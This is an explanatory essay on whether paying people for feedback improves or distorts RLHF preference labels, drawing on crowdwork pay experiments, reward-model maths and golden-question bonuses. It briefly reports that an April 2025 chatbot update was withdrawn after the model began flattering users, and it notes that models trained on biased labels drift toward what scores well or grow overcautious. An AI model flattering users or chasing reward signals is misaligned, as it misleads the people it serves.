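# Does Paying People for Feedback Improve or Distort the Signals Used to Align AI?

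## How do people's judgements become a training signal for AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training an AI model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, then go through a second phase, called post-training, that turns them into assistants. A computer can check some of an assistant's work, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests, but no such check exists for whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. For qualities like that, developers ask people to judge the answers and train the model on their judgements.

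Some of the people who judge AI responses are paid crowd workers, contractors or experts. Others are unpaid users who click a thumb icon or complain in their next message. Whether money makes the feedback better or worse depends partly on what happens to a judgement after it is given.

### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord. The developer has the model write two answers to this prompt (the text the user typed). Answer 1 lists four steps and a deadline, while answer 2 is longer, warmer and vaguer. A rater reads both and picks answer 1, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

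Real collection is more elaborate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chipmaker NVIDIA commissioned from Scale AI, a company that supplies human annotation. Annotators first scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness and a few other qualities. They then compared the two answers on a six-step scale, from "answer 1 is much better" to "answer 2 is much better", and wrote down their reasons. The scale had no midpoint because the team wanted annotators to choose between the answers. They could avoid choosing only by declaring both answers too bad to judge.

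Scale AI gave each pair to three to five people. NVIDIA's team averaged the three most similar verdicts and threw out the 10% of tasks where even those three differed widely. It also dropped the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. These steps raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise was automatic, because the team had removed disagreements. High agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, since annotators may share a prejudice.

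The next step turns choices into scores. A reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for an answer instead of more text. Its training usually rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. If r1 and r2 are the scores of the two answers, then

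P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give 50%. If deposit answer 1 scores 2 and answer 2 scores 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 3 would make it about 95%.

Training estimates the scores from raters' choices. The scores start as poor guesses, and each label adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the rater's choice more probable. The adjustment is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. For example, if the model gives answer 1 a 73% chance of being chosen, the adjustment has size 0.27 if the rater picks answer 1, and 0.73 in the opposite direction if the rater picks answer 2. If answer 1 is better, a careless click on answer 2 therefore moves the scores nearly three times as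 far as a careful click on answer 1, and only other labels can move them back.

The chatbot itself is trained after the raters have finished their work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If one of those signals is a reward model, it extrapolates from the labelled pairs to answers that no rater has seen. Training then pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores well, even where the scores reflect raters' habits that had nothing to do with quality.

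### Paid raters and users

A paid rater is anyone who judges or compares AI answers for money. Developers mostly find raters through vendors. Anthropic reports in the 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 that it works with data platforms to engage people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Raters follow instructions. Lambert notes that the developer and vendor agree on these in detail and that outsiders normally never see them. The instructions OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Someone then checks the raters' work, for instance by having several people label the same pair of answers. Raters usually judge answers to someone else's prompt, so they don't need the advice themselves and never find out whether it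 worked.

The user with a deposit to recover may well find out whether the answer was good, but most users give no feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the "love" reaction, a heart that people could add to messages from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, so collecting 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages. The hearts also clustered in certain kinds of conversation (emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations, personal writing), and people often used them to say a warm goodbye. A developer can therefore learn very little about the quality of an answer on tax law from the fact that nobody reacted to it.

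Feedback that users give unpaid while using a product is called organic feedback. It includes hearts, thumbs, follow-up messages and edits. Most of these signals are about a single answer rather than a comparison between answers, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply directly. Developers instead train a model to estimate the probability that an answer will get a particular reaction.

Two teams at Meta have used both sources in live products and weighed them differently. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. Models of user behaviour played a secondary part because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the team could control the quality and mix of the annotators' labels. The team explored five user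 signals and used two to select training examples: a thumbs-up and whether the user carried on within ten minutes. Han and colleagues worry instead that annotators who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. Yet they too kept reward models trained on annotators' labels, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and added the hearts with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. OpenAI also added a thumbs signal to an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter people.

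Paid raters and users therefore differ not only in pay but also in the instructions they get, how their judgements are checked, and whether they asked the question themselves. These factors can vary separately. Some of Meta's annotators chatted with the characters themselves and judged the replies as they came. On Arena, a public website for comparing models, unpaid visitors put their own question to two models and vote for the better answer.

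### How much still rests on human feedback in 2026

People and models of their preferences now score a smaller share of AI answers than they used to. Automatic checks cover much of the training in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. For the rest, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a scheme in which an AI grader scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. For a legal question about a deposit, a rubric might award two points for naming the legal deadline and subtract three for inventing a statute.

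Developers combine these ingredients in different proportions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an RLHF stage between two stages of training on checkable tasks. The grader in the RLHF stage is a large language model that NVIDIA trained to reproduce human helpfulness scores and rankings. Its training data mixed NVIDIA's own collection of annotators' judgements with votes from Arena and synthetic safety examples, so the grader learned from both commissioned and volunteered opinions. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same mix. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, wrote rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify, and had the model grade its own outputs during training, using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) involved no new human labels. Its RLHF stage used an existing public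 reward model and trained on the prompts, but not the preferences, from a well-known collection of human preferences.

People still have to write or check the criteria, and it is not clear that criteria capture what an expert sees. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, both by comparing pieces in pairs and by scoring them against rubrics. The team had prompted one model to write each piece at three levels of quality, so it knew the intended order. Pairwise comparisons recovered that order far better than rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 (1 would be a perfect match), and took less than half the time. The study is small, covers a single profession, uses artificial differences in quality, and tests grading rather than training, but it is a reason to doubt that rubrics will make plain preferences obsolete.

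People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they score a shrinking fraction of the answers. Each label probably matters more as a result, because a grader that learns from very few annotations has few others to offset a bad one.

### What payment can change

Payment may affect the effort, honesty and representativeness of people's judgements. Effort is how carefully a person examines the answers. A rater who reads only the opening sentence of each answer and clicks produces a label that looks exactly like a careful one. Honesty is whether people report what they think. Someone may study both answers, prefer the second, and choose the first because the checker seems to want it. Representativeness is whether the judges represent the people the model serves. A panel of diligent, candid lawyers can still be the wrong panel for a chatbot whose users are mostly students.

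Lambert lists as open questions whether labels collected in a workplace transfer to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. If a careful, honest rater follows the guidelines against their own taste, the label records the developer's preference rather than the rater's.

The seriousness of a failure in any of these depends on the kind of error it produces. If ten parents at the finish line time a 100-metre school race with stopwatches, some will press the button a little early and some a little late, but the average of their times will be close to the true time. Such errors are random noise, which favours no side and averages out as measurements accumulate. But if all the parents start their watches when they hear the starting pistol instead of when they see the smoke, every time will be about 0.3 seconds too short, because sound takes about that long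 to travel 100 metres. This is systematic bias, which leans one way and remains however many people measure.

Preference labels can tolerate a good deal of random noise. The lawyers' individual comparisons matched the intended order only about 67% of the time, but pooling the roughly 50 comparisons for each task produced a ranking close to the right one. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this on reward models by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of the pairs in four public datasets. They report that performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, which is a little generous. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, and the bottom of that range is a serious loss because random guessing already gets half the pairs right.

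The damage is not worse because the better answer still wins most comparisons. In the deposit example, 73% of people prefer answer 1. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, answer 1 still wins 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 59% of the time, but the score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 1 to about 0.37. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%.

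Collecting more labels does not remove bias. If hurried raters tend to choose the longer answer, each additional label from them trains the reward model to score longer answers higher. Developers can correct for a bias only if they know about it. Nie and colleagues filter their pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that their preference model does not rely on either. Wang and colleagues found that the second answer won 41.6% of their comparisons and the first only 36.5%, perhaps because people favoured what they had read last or because stronger models had written more of the second answers. NVIDIA's later grader received every pair in both orders, which cancels a preference for position. Low effort may therefore be nearly harmless or quite damaging, depending on how raters choose when they do not read the answers.

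"Paying" also covers three different practices. A café that gives a free coffee to anyone who fills in a comment card is paying people to take part, which most obviously affects who answers. If it raises the reward to two coffees, it is paying more, which might lead customers to think longer or might just bring in more cards. If it gives the coffee only to customers who leave five stars, it is paying for a particular result, and customers will leave five stars to get it. Developers who pay for results usually tie the bonus to a proxy for quality, such as matching a known answer or agreeing with other raters, and raters can then aim for the proxy instead. Evidence about one of these practices is weak evidence about the others. Someone who labels for a living already receives a wage, so the developer who hires them has to decide how much to pay and what to pay for.

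## Does higher pay make people judge more carefully?

Economic theory gives little support to the idea that paying raters more for each preference label makes them more careful. Reading two answers to the end takes longer than skimming them and earns the same fee, so a rater who cared only about money would do the worst work the developer accepts and move on to the next pair. A higher fee raises the reward for careless and careful labels equally, so on this reasoning it should increase the number of labels but not their quality.

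Most experiments on this question took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks at a stated price and workers choose which to do. If a client rejects a finished task, the worker earns nothing for it and their approval rating falls, which can shut them out of later work.

### More work of the same quality

Mason and Watts published the best-known of these experiments in 2009. In one task, which Watts described to The Penn Gazette, a university magazine, they paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera photographs back in order. The photographs were taken two seconds apart, which made the task hard when traffic was slow. In the other task, people looked for words in a jumble of letters. Without telling the participants, the researchers assigned each of them to one of three pay grades. Better-paid people did more tasks but were no more accurate. Higher pay just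 led people who were bad at the task to do more bad work.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe the extra money as a fixed reward for each completed task, while the magazine calls it a bonus for accuracy. They find the result unsurprising because a fixed reward gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

Mason and Watts had a different explanation: anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount against the first figure one sees. In a survey after the task, workers at every pay level said a fair price would be more than they had received, and better-paid workers named higher prices. Workers on the top rate therefore felt no better treated than those on the bottom rate. The survey fits this account, but accuracy would also have stayed flat if workers simply had nothing to gain from taking more care.

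Yin and colleagues tested anchoring more directly by giving each worker two similar tasks in a row, such as finding five differences between two pictures, with a possible bonus on each for a good result. When the bonus stayed the same across both tasks, workers were about equally accurate at 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents. But between the first task and the second, workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved by 0.30 differences more than workers who stayed at 4, while those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 did worse by 0.76 differences relative to workers who stayed at 32. Cutting the rate halfway through a project may therefore reduce care by more than starting at a high rate would have increased it.

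In 2011, Rogstadius and colleagues varied both the pay for a task and its stated purpose. They too found that higher pay did not improve accuracy, but they got better work by presenting the task as a way of helping others. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner had workers mark cells in images. Giving the task a worthwhile purpose attracted more workers and increased output, but did not clearly improve accuracy. Telling workers that nobody would keep their labels lowered the share of cells they marked to within two pixels by 7.2%. A rater who suspects that a developer ignores the labels might also be less careful, whatever the pay.

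### When extra pay did buy care

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got the opposite result from Mason and Watts. They recruited 1,000 workers, for a base fee of 50 cents each, to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar however well they did. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who got only the 50 cents.

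Ho and colleagues favour an explanation based on the client's power to reject work. Workers do not know how many mistakes they must find to get paid, so they aim higher when more money is at stake. To test whether workers worry about rejection, the team guaranteed some of them payment for finding a single mistake, and every article had one near the top. At the base pay of 50 cents, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee. The team argues that workers in earlier experiments had less reason to aim higher when the pay rose, because either the task was easy or the instructions showed them what counted as good work.

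Fear of rejection can't fully explain why higher pay improved the work. Guaranteeing payment lowered performance by about the same amount in both groups, 1.3 mistakes with the extra dollar and 1.5 without it, so the dollar helped about as much when workers were sure of payment as when they were not. Gratitude for a surprise doesn't explain the improvement either, because in a further experiment the quality was the same whether workers learned of the extra money before or after they accepted the job. Perhaps some people work harder when they think the pay is fair.

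Other results are also mixed. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a paper on a toolkit for collecting conversations from crowd workers, cites one study in which higher pay significantly improved the data and another in which quality rose with pay up to a point and then fell. In *You Get What You Pay For*, Robertson and Yoon tested Mechanical Turk as a source of participants for legal research and found that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected workers' effort and attention.

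Quality might fall when pay is very high. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about language annotation, which is much closer to preference labelling than sorting photographs is. Respondents wanted at least $13.72 an hour on average and said that higher pay made them try harder. But one said that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before other workers take the rest. These are workers' opinions about their own behaviour, not measurements of it. A developer could also prevent the rush by reserving a fixed share of the work for each rater.

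A raise should therefore help most when extra effort improves the work and workers are unsure what standard they have to meet. Raters with pages of written guidance, like those who worked on InstructGPT, have less reason to be unsure. If Ho and colleagues are right about the cause, a raise would improve these raters' work less than it improved the proofreaders' work.

### Paying by the label, the minute or the discovery

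Mason and Watts found that the quality of work depended on the form of payment but not on the amount. Workers on a piece rate were paid for each task they finished, while workers on a quota were paid only after finishing a whole set. The quota produced better work for less money, perhaps because someone halfway through a set has a reason to keep going.

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller comparison, using a task from the website Planet Hunters. Volunteers there look for planets in graphs of stars' brightness, recorded by the Kepler space telescope. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly and the graph dips. Many dips are hard to tell from ordinary flickering, so people miss real ones and mark false ones. The researchers gave workers on Mechanical Turk graphs that volunteers had already examined, some of which contained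 simulated dips at known places. They randomly assigned each worker to be paid per graph, per mark or per minute, regardless of accuracy.

The team first set the rates so that someone who behaved like a volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour under any scheme. But workers paid per mark made 1.96 marks per graph, compared with the volunteers' 1.25, and worked fast enough to earn about $11 an hour on average, with some earning over $30. For the main experiment, with 356 new workers, the team cut the fee per mark from 4.5 cents to 2 and the fee per graph from 5.6 cents to 3.3, which brought hourly earnings close together across schemes.

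| Who examined the graphs | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were real dips | Real dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | not comparable | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Workers paid per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Workers paid per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Workers paid per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Each group did more of what it was paid for. Workers paid per graph hurried and missed the most dips. Those paid per mark made 41% more marks than those paid a wage, but found slightly fewer of the real dips. Workers paid a wage spent over 60% more time on each graph than those paid per graph. Some of that extra time was idle, since they were inactive 15% of the time rather than 10%, but their marks were the most accurate.

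The amount of pay seems to have mattered less. When the team cut the fee per mark by more than half, the number of marks per graph fell only from 1.96 to 1.90. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two rounds, and even the workers on an unchanged wage worked more slowly in the second. Still, the result fits Mason and Watts's finding.

The more careful work under the wage cost more. At 8 cents a minute, a graph cost about 4.6 cents under the wage and 3.3 cents under the piece rate, so the same budget would buy 40% more graphs at the piece rate. But on the hardest graphs, workers paid per graph missed far more dips than either the volunteers or workers paid per mark. This is a systematic bias toward reporting no dip, whereas if hurried workers made only random errors, the larger and sloppier set might be the better purchase. In preference labelling, a hurried rater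 might likewise keep missing an invented statute in the middle of a fluent answer.

Piece rates do better where bad work is easy to see. Mao and colleagues cite Lazear's study of Safelite, an American windscreen fitter, where productivity rose 44% after the company switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Safelite had a policy that discouraged shoddy fitting. Nobody is likely to complain about one careless preference label the way a customer would about a leaking windscreen.

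Paying for each discovery raises a different problem for developers. If a developer paid raters for every factual error they reported in an answer, the planet results suggest that raters would report more errors without necessarily catching more of the real ones. A model trained on those reports might become overly cautious. This could happen even if the raters were honest. Mao and colleagues suspected that when the truth is ambiguous, people paid for each mark may sincerely "see" more dips.

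### Volunteers and paid workers on the same task

The volunteers at Planet Hunters found slightly more of the real dips than any paid group, but workers paid a wage made fewer false marks. The difficulty of the graph mattered more. On the easiest graphs, the volunteers' marks were significantly less likely to be right than those of workers paid a wage or a fee per graph. On the hardest graphs, the volunteers' marks were more likely to be right than those of both piece-rate groups.

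These groups differed in more than pay. Some volunteers were keen amateur astronomers who discussed planets on the site's forum and wrote their own analysis software, while the paid workers had only a short tutorial. The two groups also used slightly different screens. The results show that people with modest pay and little training can roughly match volunteers, but they don't show how the same volunteers would have behaved if paid.

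Pay may also affect who keeps answering. *Quizz* (2015) compared unpaid players of an online quiz with paid workers who answered the same kind of question. Unpaid players who did badly tended to drop out, while paid workers who did badly kept submitting poor answers, under both piece rates and hourly pay. The unpaid players usually answered within 10 seconds, apparently from knowledge they already had, while the paid workers took about a minute. Some of the paid workers were competent, but they contributed less information in total than the unpaid players.

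A quiz player has an obvious reason to leave when the questions are too hard. A rater comparing two answers on tax law may not notice that they know too little to judge, and even if they do, the fee gives them a reason to continue. Fear of having their work rejected partly offsets that incentive. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped, many said they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some worried about their approval rating, and others did not want to submit bad data.

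*Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (2020) cites earlier research that found volunteers' answers are often as reliable as those of paid workers, but volunteers take longer and more often leave tasks unfinished. A developer who needs every pair in a set labelled by a deadline will therefore probably have to pay someone.

### Can payment reduce effort?

Paying people to do something can reduce their own willingness to do it, an effect called crowding out. For example, someone who gladly gives a neighbour a lift to the station may feel insulted by an offer of 50 cents for it. Richard Titmuss made the idea famous in 1970, when he compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with America's partly commercial system. He argued that payment weakens the wish to give and also lowers the quality of the blood, because people who sell blood have a reason to hide an illness.

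"Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested how bonuses affect performance on IQ test questions. As Ho and colleagues summarise it, college students answered fifty questions, some students for no bonus and others for a bonus on each correct answer. A large enough bonus improved performance, but a very small one made it worse than no bonus at all. One reading is that students who had been trying out of pride or interest began to treat the test as a badly paid job. Ho and colleagues note that not all psychologists accept this.

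Field evidence on blood donation has contradicted Titmuss. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that more people gave blood at American Red Cross drives that offered gifts, especially valuable ones, and that the share of people found ineligible did not rise. A substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive, so the total supply grew by less than the figures for a single drive imply.

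Tiny payments also did no harm in a much larger experiment than the one with the IQ questions. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) paid 9,800 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. A bonus of a tenth of a cent per 100 points raised the number of presses by 24% over no bonus, although a sizeable share of the 208 academics who forecast the results had expected crowding out, in which a small payment reduces effort. A bonus of one cent per 100 points raised presses by 33% over no bonus, and ten cents added only another 7%. Messages that compared workers with others, or told them that the task mattered, raised effort by 15 to 21%, less than the smallest bonus did.

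These findings conflict less than they seem to. Pressing keys is dull, and the workers had come to earn money, so they had little other motivation for a small payment to weaken. Crowding out is more likely when people already care about the activity and the payment is too small to make up for the motivation it displaces. Raters who label for a living resemble the key-pressers. Users who correct a chatbot because they want a better answer already have a motive, and a token reward for each thumbs-up or thumbs-down might weaken it, though the blood drives are a reason not to assume that it would.

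### From right answers to matters of taste

In *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, Andersen and Lau (2018) paid 364 Mechanical Turk workers $2, $4, $6 or $8 to follow a simulated election campaign, read whatever they chose about the candidates and vote. Unlike putting photographs in order or finding planted spelling mistakes, this task has no right answer. The study could take an hour, long enough that poorly paid workers might lose patience.

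Pay made no systematic difference to how long people read, how they voted or how much they felt they knew. The $8 group opened the most items in the primary election, about 43 on average, but the $6 group opened the fewest, about 32. Lower-paid people were more confident in one of their two votes. With dozens of comparisons, a few such differences will turn up by chance. Higher pay may have made people more attentive, since 86 to 88% of the $2 group passed two attention checks and everyone in the better-paid groups did. But the gap was not statistically significant, and it had disappeared by the later stage of the study, when tired people should have done worst. With only 70 to 99 people at each rate, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

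Andersen and Lau point out that the studies in which higher pay improved work all used tasks whose results a client could check. If higher pay makes workers try harder because they fear having their work rejected, the effect should be weaker where the client cannot tell a careless answer from a sincere one. This applies to preference ratings, because a developer cannot reject a rater's preference as wrong. A developer could drop raters who often disagree with the others, but that would also punish honest raters with unusual tastes.

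Most preference labels are only partly a matter of taste. In the comparison between two answers about a landlord's deposit, the stated deadline is either correct or not, and a rater who spends another minute checking it may catch an error. Whether the warmer tone is better is closer to a matter of taste, and another minute of thought may not improve on the first reaction. Where higher pay makes raters more careful, it should mainly improve their judgments of fact. It could also change the overall verdict, because a rater who finds a wrong deadline will probably give less weight to the tone.

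The form of payment could matter more for judgments of taste than it did for finding planets. A graph contains a fixed number of dips, so a worker who marks too many has made a factual error. There is no such fact to correct a rater who slightly prefers whichever answer is quicker to judge, and checks on agreement between raters will not catch this habit if the fee per label encourages it in all of them.

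## Does it help to tie pay to checked answers?

A fee per label pays the same for careless and careful judgements. The obvious remedy is performance-based pay, a bonus that depends on the measured quality of the work. To offer one, a developer must tell good work from bad, at least on a sample. This is easy when the task is to find planted spelling mistakes, but much harder when it is to compare two chatbot answers that sensible people might rank differently.

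### Bonuses that improved the work

Ho and colleagues offered some of their proofreaders the extra dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. These proofreaders improved as much as those who got the dollar unconditionally, but only about half of them earned it, so their average pay was 97 cents instead of $1.50.

The bonus also seems to have replaced fear of rejection as workers' reason to be thorough. Guaranteeing the base fee had made other workers less thorough, but it made no significant difference to workers with a target. On Mechanical Turk a client can pay a bonus only after accepting the work, so anyone who expected to reach the target had little reason to worry about rejection.

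The team then varied the target and the size of the bonus. Targets of 25% and 75% both seemed to help, though the evidence for 25% was weaker. A target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought they couldn't reach it and gave up. A bonus of 5 cents did very little, while larger bonuses did more, with diminishing returns.

This pattern may explain why two earlier studies did not find an effect. One offered a 3-cent bonus on top of a 30-cent fee, which was probably too little to motivate workers. Yin and colleagues paid a base fee of only 1 cent, so even their smallest bonus may have been enough to get workers' best effort.

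The wording of the target mattered too. Workers whose target was 25% of the mistakes other workers had found caught 1.9 more mistakes than workers whose target was five. Each article had 20 planted mistakes, so the 25% target was five at most. Workers with the 25% target didn't know how many mistakes there were, so they may have aimed higher to be safe.

### Bonuses that made no difference

When Ho and colleagues asked people to transcribe handwriting, a dollar bonus barely changed their accuracy. Workers without the bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. But the bonus also failed on short recordings of heavily accented speech, where workers without it got only 75.4% right, since a bonus doesn't make unclear words easier to hear.

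Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder, and they used time as a rough measure of effort. Workers who spent longer proofreading found more mistakes, with 0.42 more for each extra minute. Slower workers were also more accurate at judging whether pairs of pictures were identical. On that task, the conditional dollar worked better than even an unconditional one. On the handwriting and audio tasks, slower workers were no more accurate. The team therefore recommends running a small trial at a fixed fee before offering a bonus. If slower workers don't do better in the trial, a bonus is unlikely to help. The test is crude, because slow workers may differ from quick ones in skill as well as effort.

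In the team's model of these results, a worker chooses the quality of work, q, that maximises

base × P(base | q) + bonus × P(bonus | q) − cost(q)

The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment, and the cost term is the worker's effort. The first term represents the fear of rejection, which standard models leave out. The bonus gives the worker another reason to do good work only if they believe that trying harder will noticeably improve their chance of getting it.

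That belief may have been missing in a recent experiment on a task closer to AI training. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Everyone got £1.95, and half the participants could also win £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus did not improve accuracy. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, which made it worth about 7.5 pence to them.

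Trying harder might not have helped participants much. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, and raters who don't know the rules need training more than a bonus. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other factors.

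A single preference label can involve both kinds of task. A bonus might get more raters to check whether the deposit answer gives a deadline, but raters may need legal knowledge, which a bonus can't provide, to notice that a cited statute does not exist.

### Paying people to say what they believe

A bonus for accuracy can also make people more honest. The best evidence comes from political surveys, in which Americans often give different answers to factual questions depending on which party they support. Some may believe the answer that makes their party look good, while others may know or suspect that it is wrong and give it anyway to support their side.

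Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples in 2004 and 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president, so overly positive answers usually favored Republicans and overly negative ones favored Democrats. Among people with a party leaning, 39.6% of answers were wrong in a way that favored their own party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. When the researchers offered $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the bias fell to 6.1 points. They limited the time for each question so that people couldn't look up the answers, so the drop suggests that many respondents had known, or could have worked out, answers less favorable to their party than those that unpaid respondents gave.

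*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports similar results from different questions and samples. According to Prior and colleagues, small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half, and it shrank further when respondents could also earn money by answering "don't know". People often knew that they didn't know the answer, but gave their party's line when they weren't paid. A developer might therefore get more honest labels by paying raters to admit that they cannot judge a pair, as long as the payment is low enough that they don't say so about every pair.

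Money may not be necessary. In 2008, Prior and colleagues instead gave some respondents a short message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research. Bias was 9.9 points with neither the payment nor the message, 3.8 with the payment and 3.4 with the message. Each group had only 200 to 250 people, so these figures are imprecise, but the message clearly did not do much worse than the money.

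The message reduced bias but barely improved accuracy. The share of correct answers rose from 33.2% to 33.5%, while flattering errors became less common and unflattering errors more common. Respondents apparently distrusted the convenient answer without knowing the right one. This would still be an improvement for a reward model, because the remaining errors are less one-sided.

These payments rewarded respondents for giving the answer the researchers would mark as correct. A respondent who thought the government faked its unemployment figures would still have earned a dollar by repeating them. This matters little when the answer key contains official statistics, but a great deal when it contains somebody's preferences.

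### A bonus for paying attention

Developers who want to pay for careful labels can use golden questions, tasks with a known answer that they mix in with the others to check the rater. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse how such a check should work for preference labels. In one version of their model, a rater attends to each pair with probability t and otherwise guesses. If an attentive rater would choose answer 1 with probability p, then

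P(rater chooses answer 1) = t × p + (1 − t)/2

Suppose that raters choose the better deposit answer 73% of the time when they read the pair and 50% of the time when they guess. A rater who reads half the pairs and guesses on the rest will choose it 61.5% of the time. If raters who read every pair were split evenly between the two answers, all three kinds of rater would choose it half the time, and nobody could use their choices to tell them apart.

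Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) wants careful labels, but the rater (the agent) has to do the work. The company can see the labels but not how attentive the rater was. It announces a payment rule, and the rater then chooses the level of attention that leaves them best off. Under the rule that Liu, Cai and colleagues study most closely, everyone gets base pay, and raters whose answers to the golden questions suggest enough attention also get a bonus.

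Suppose a batch contains ten golden questions, which attentive raters get right 95% of the time, and raters earn a bonus for getting at least nine right. A fully attentive rater earns the bonus about 91% of the time, and a half-attentive one about 19%. Going from half to full attention raises the chance of the bonus by 72 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for a rater who would accept less than about 72% of the bonus for the extra effort.

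Now suppose that the questions are contested, and attentive raters choose the keyed answer only 65% of the time:

| Rater's attention | Right answers, clear questions | Passes, clear questions | Right answers, contested questions | Passes, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 95% | 91% | 65% | 9% |
| Half the pairs | 72.5% | 19% | 57.5% | 3% |
| No pairs | 50% | 1% | 50% | 1% |

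On contested questions, going from half to full attention raises a rater's chance of earning the bonus by only 5 percentage points. Most attentive raters miss the bonus, and hardly any rater has a reason to try for it. Lowering the pass mark to six out of ten lets more raters pass but doesn't make the test much better at telling them apart, since fully attentive raters pass 75% of the time, half-attentive ones 57%, and pure guessers 38%. A test would need roughly 200 contested questions to separate full from half attention as well as ten clear ones do.

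Even with clear questions, the bonus has to be large enough to justify effort on the whole batch. Raters don't know which ten questions are golden, so they must attend to every question to be sure of attending to those. They could instead guess on every pair, which takes no effort but lowers their chance of the bonus by 90 percentage points. If a batch has 100 pairs and the bonus is $5, reading every pair beats guessing only if the rater values the effort at less than about 4.5 cents a pair, or $2.70 an hour at a minute a pair. A rater who values it at more than this would do better to guess throughout and keep the base pay, unless they feared losing the job.

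### Why more golden questions help slowly

Raters can respond to a more reliable test by putting in less effort. If their behavior didn't change, adding golden questions would quickly make the test almost perfect, and the chance of failing a rater who was comfortably above the standard would shrink exponentially.

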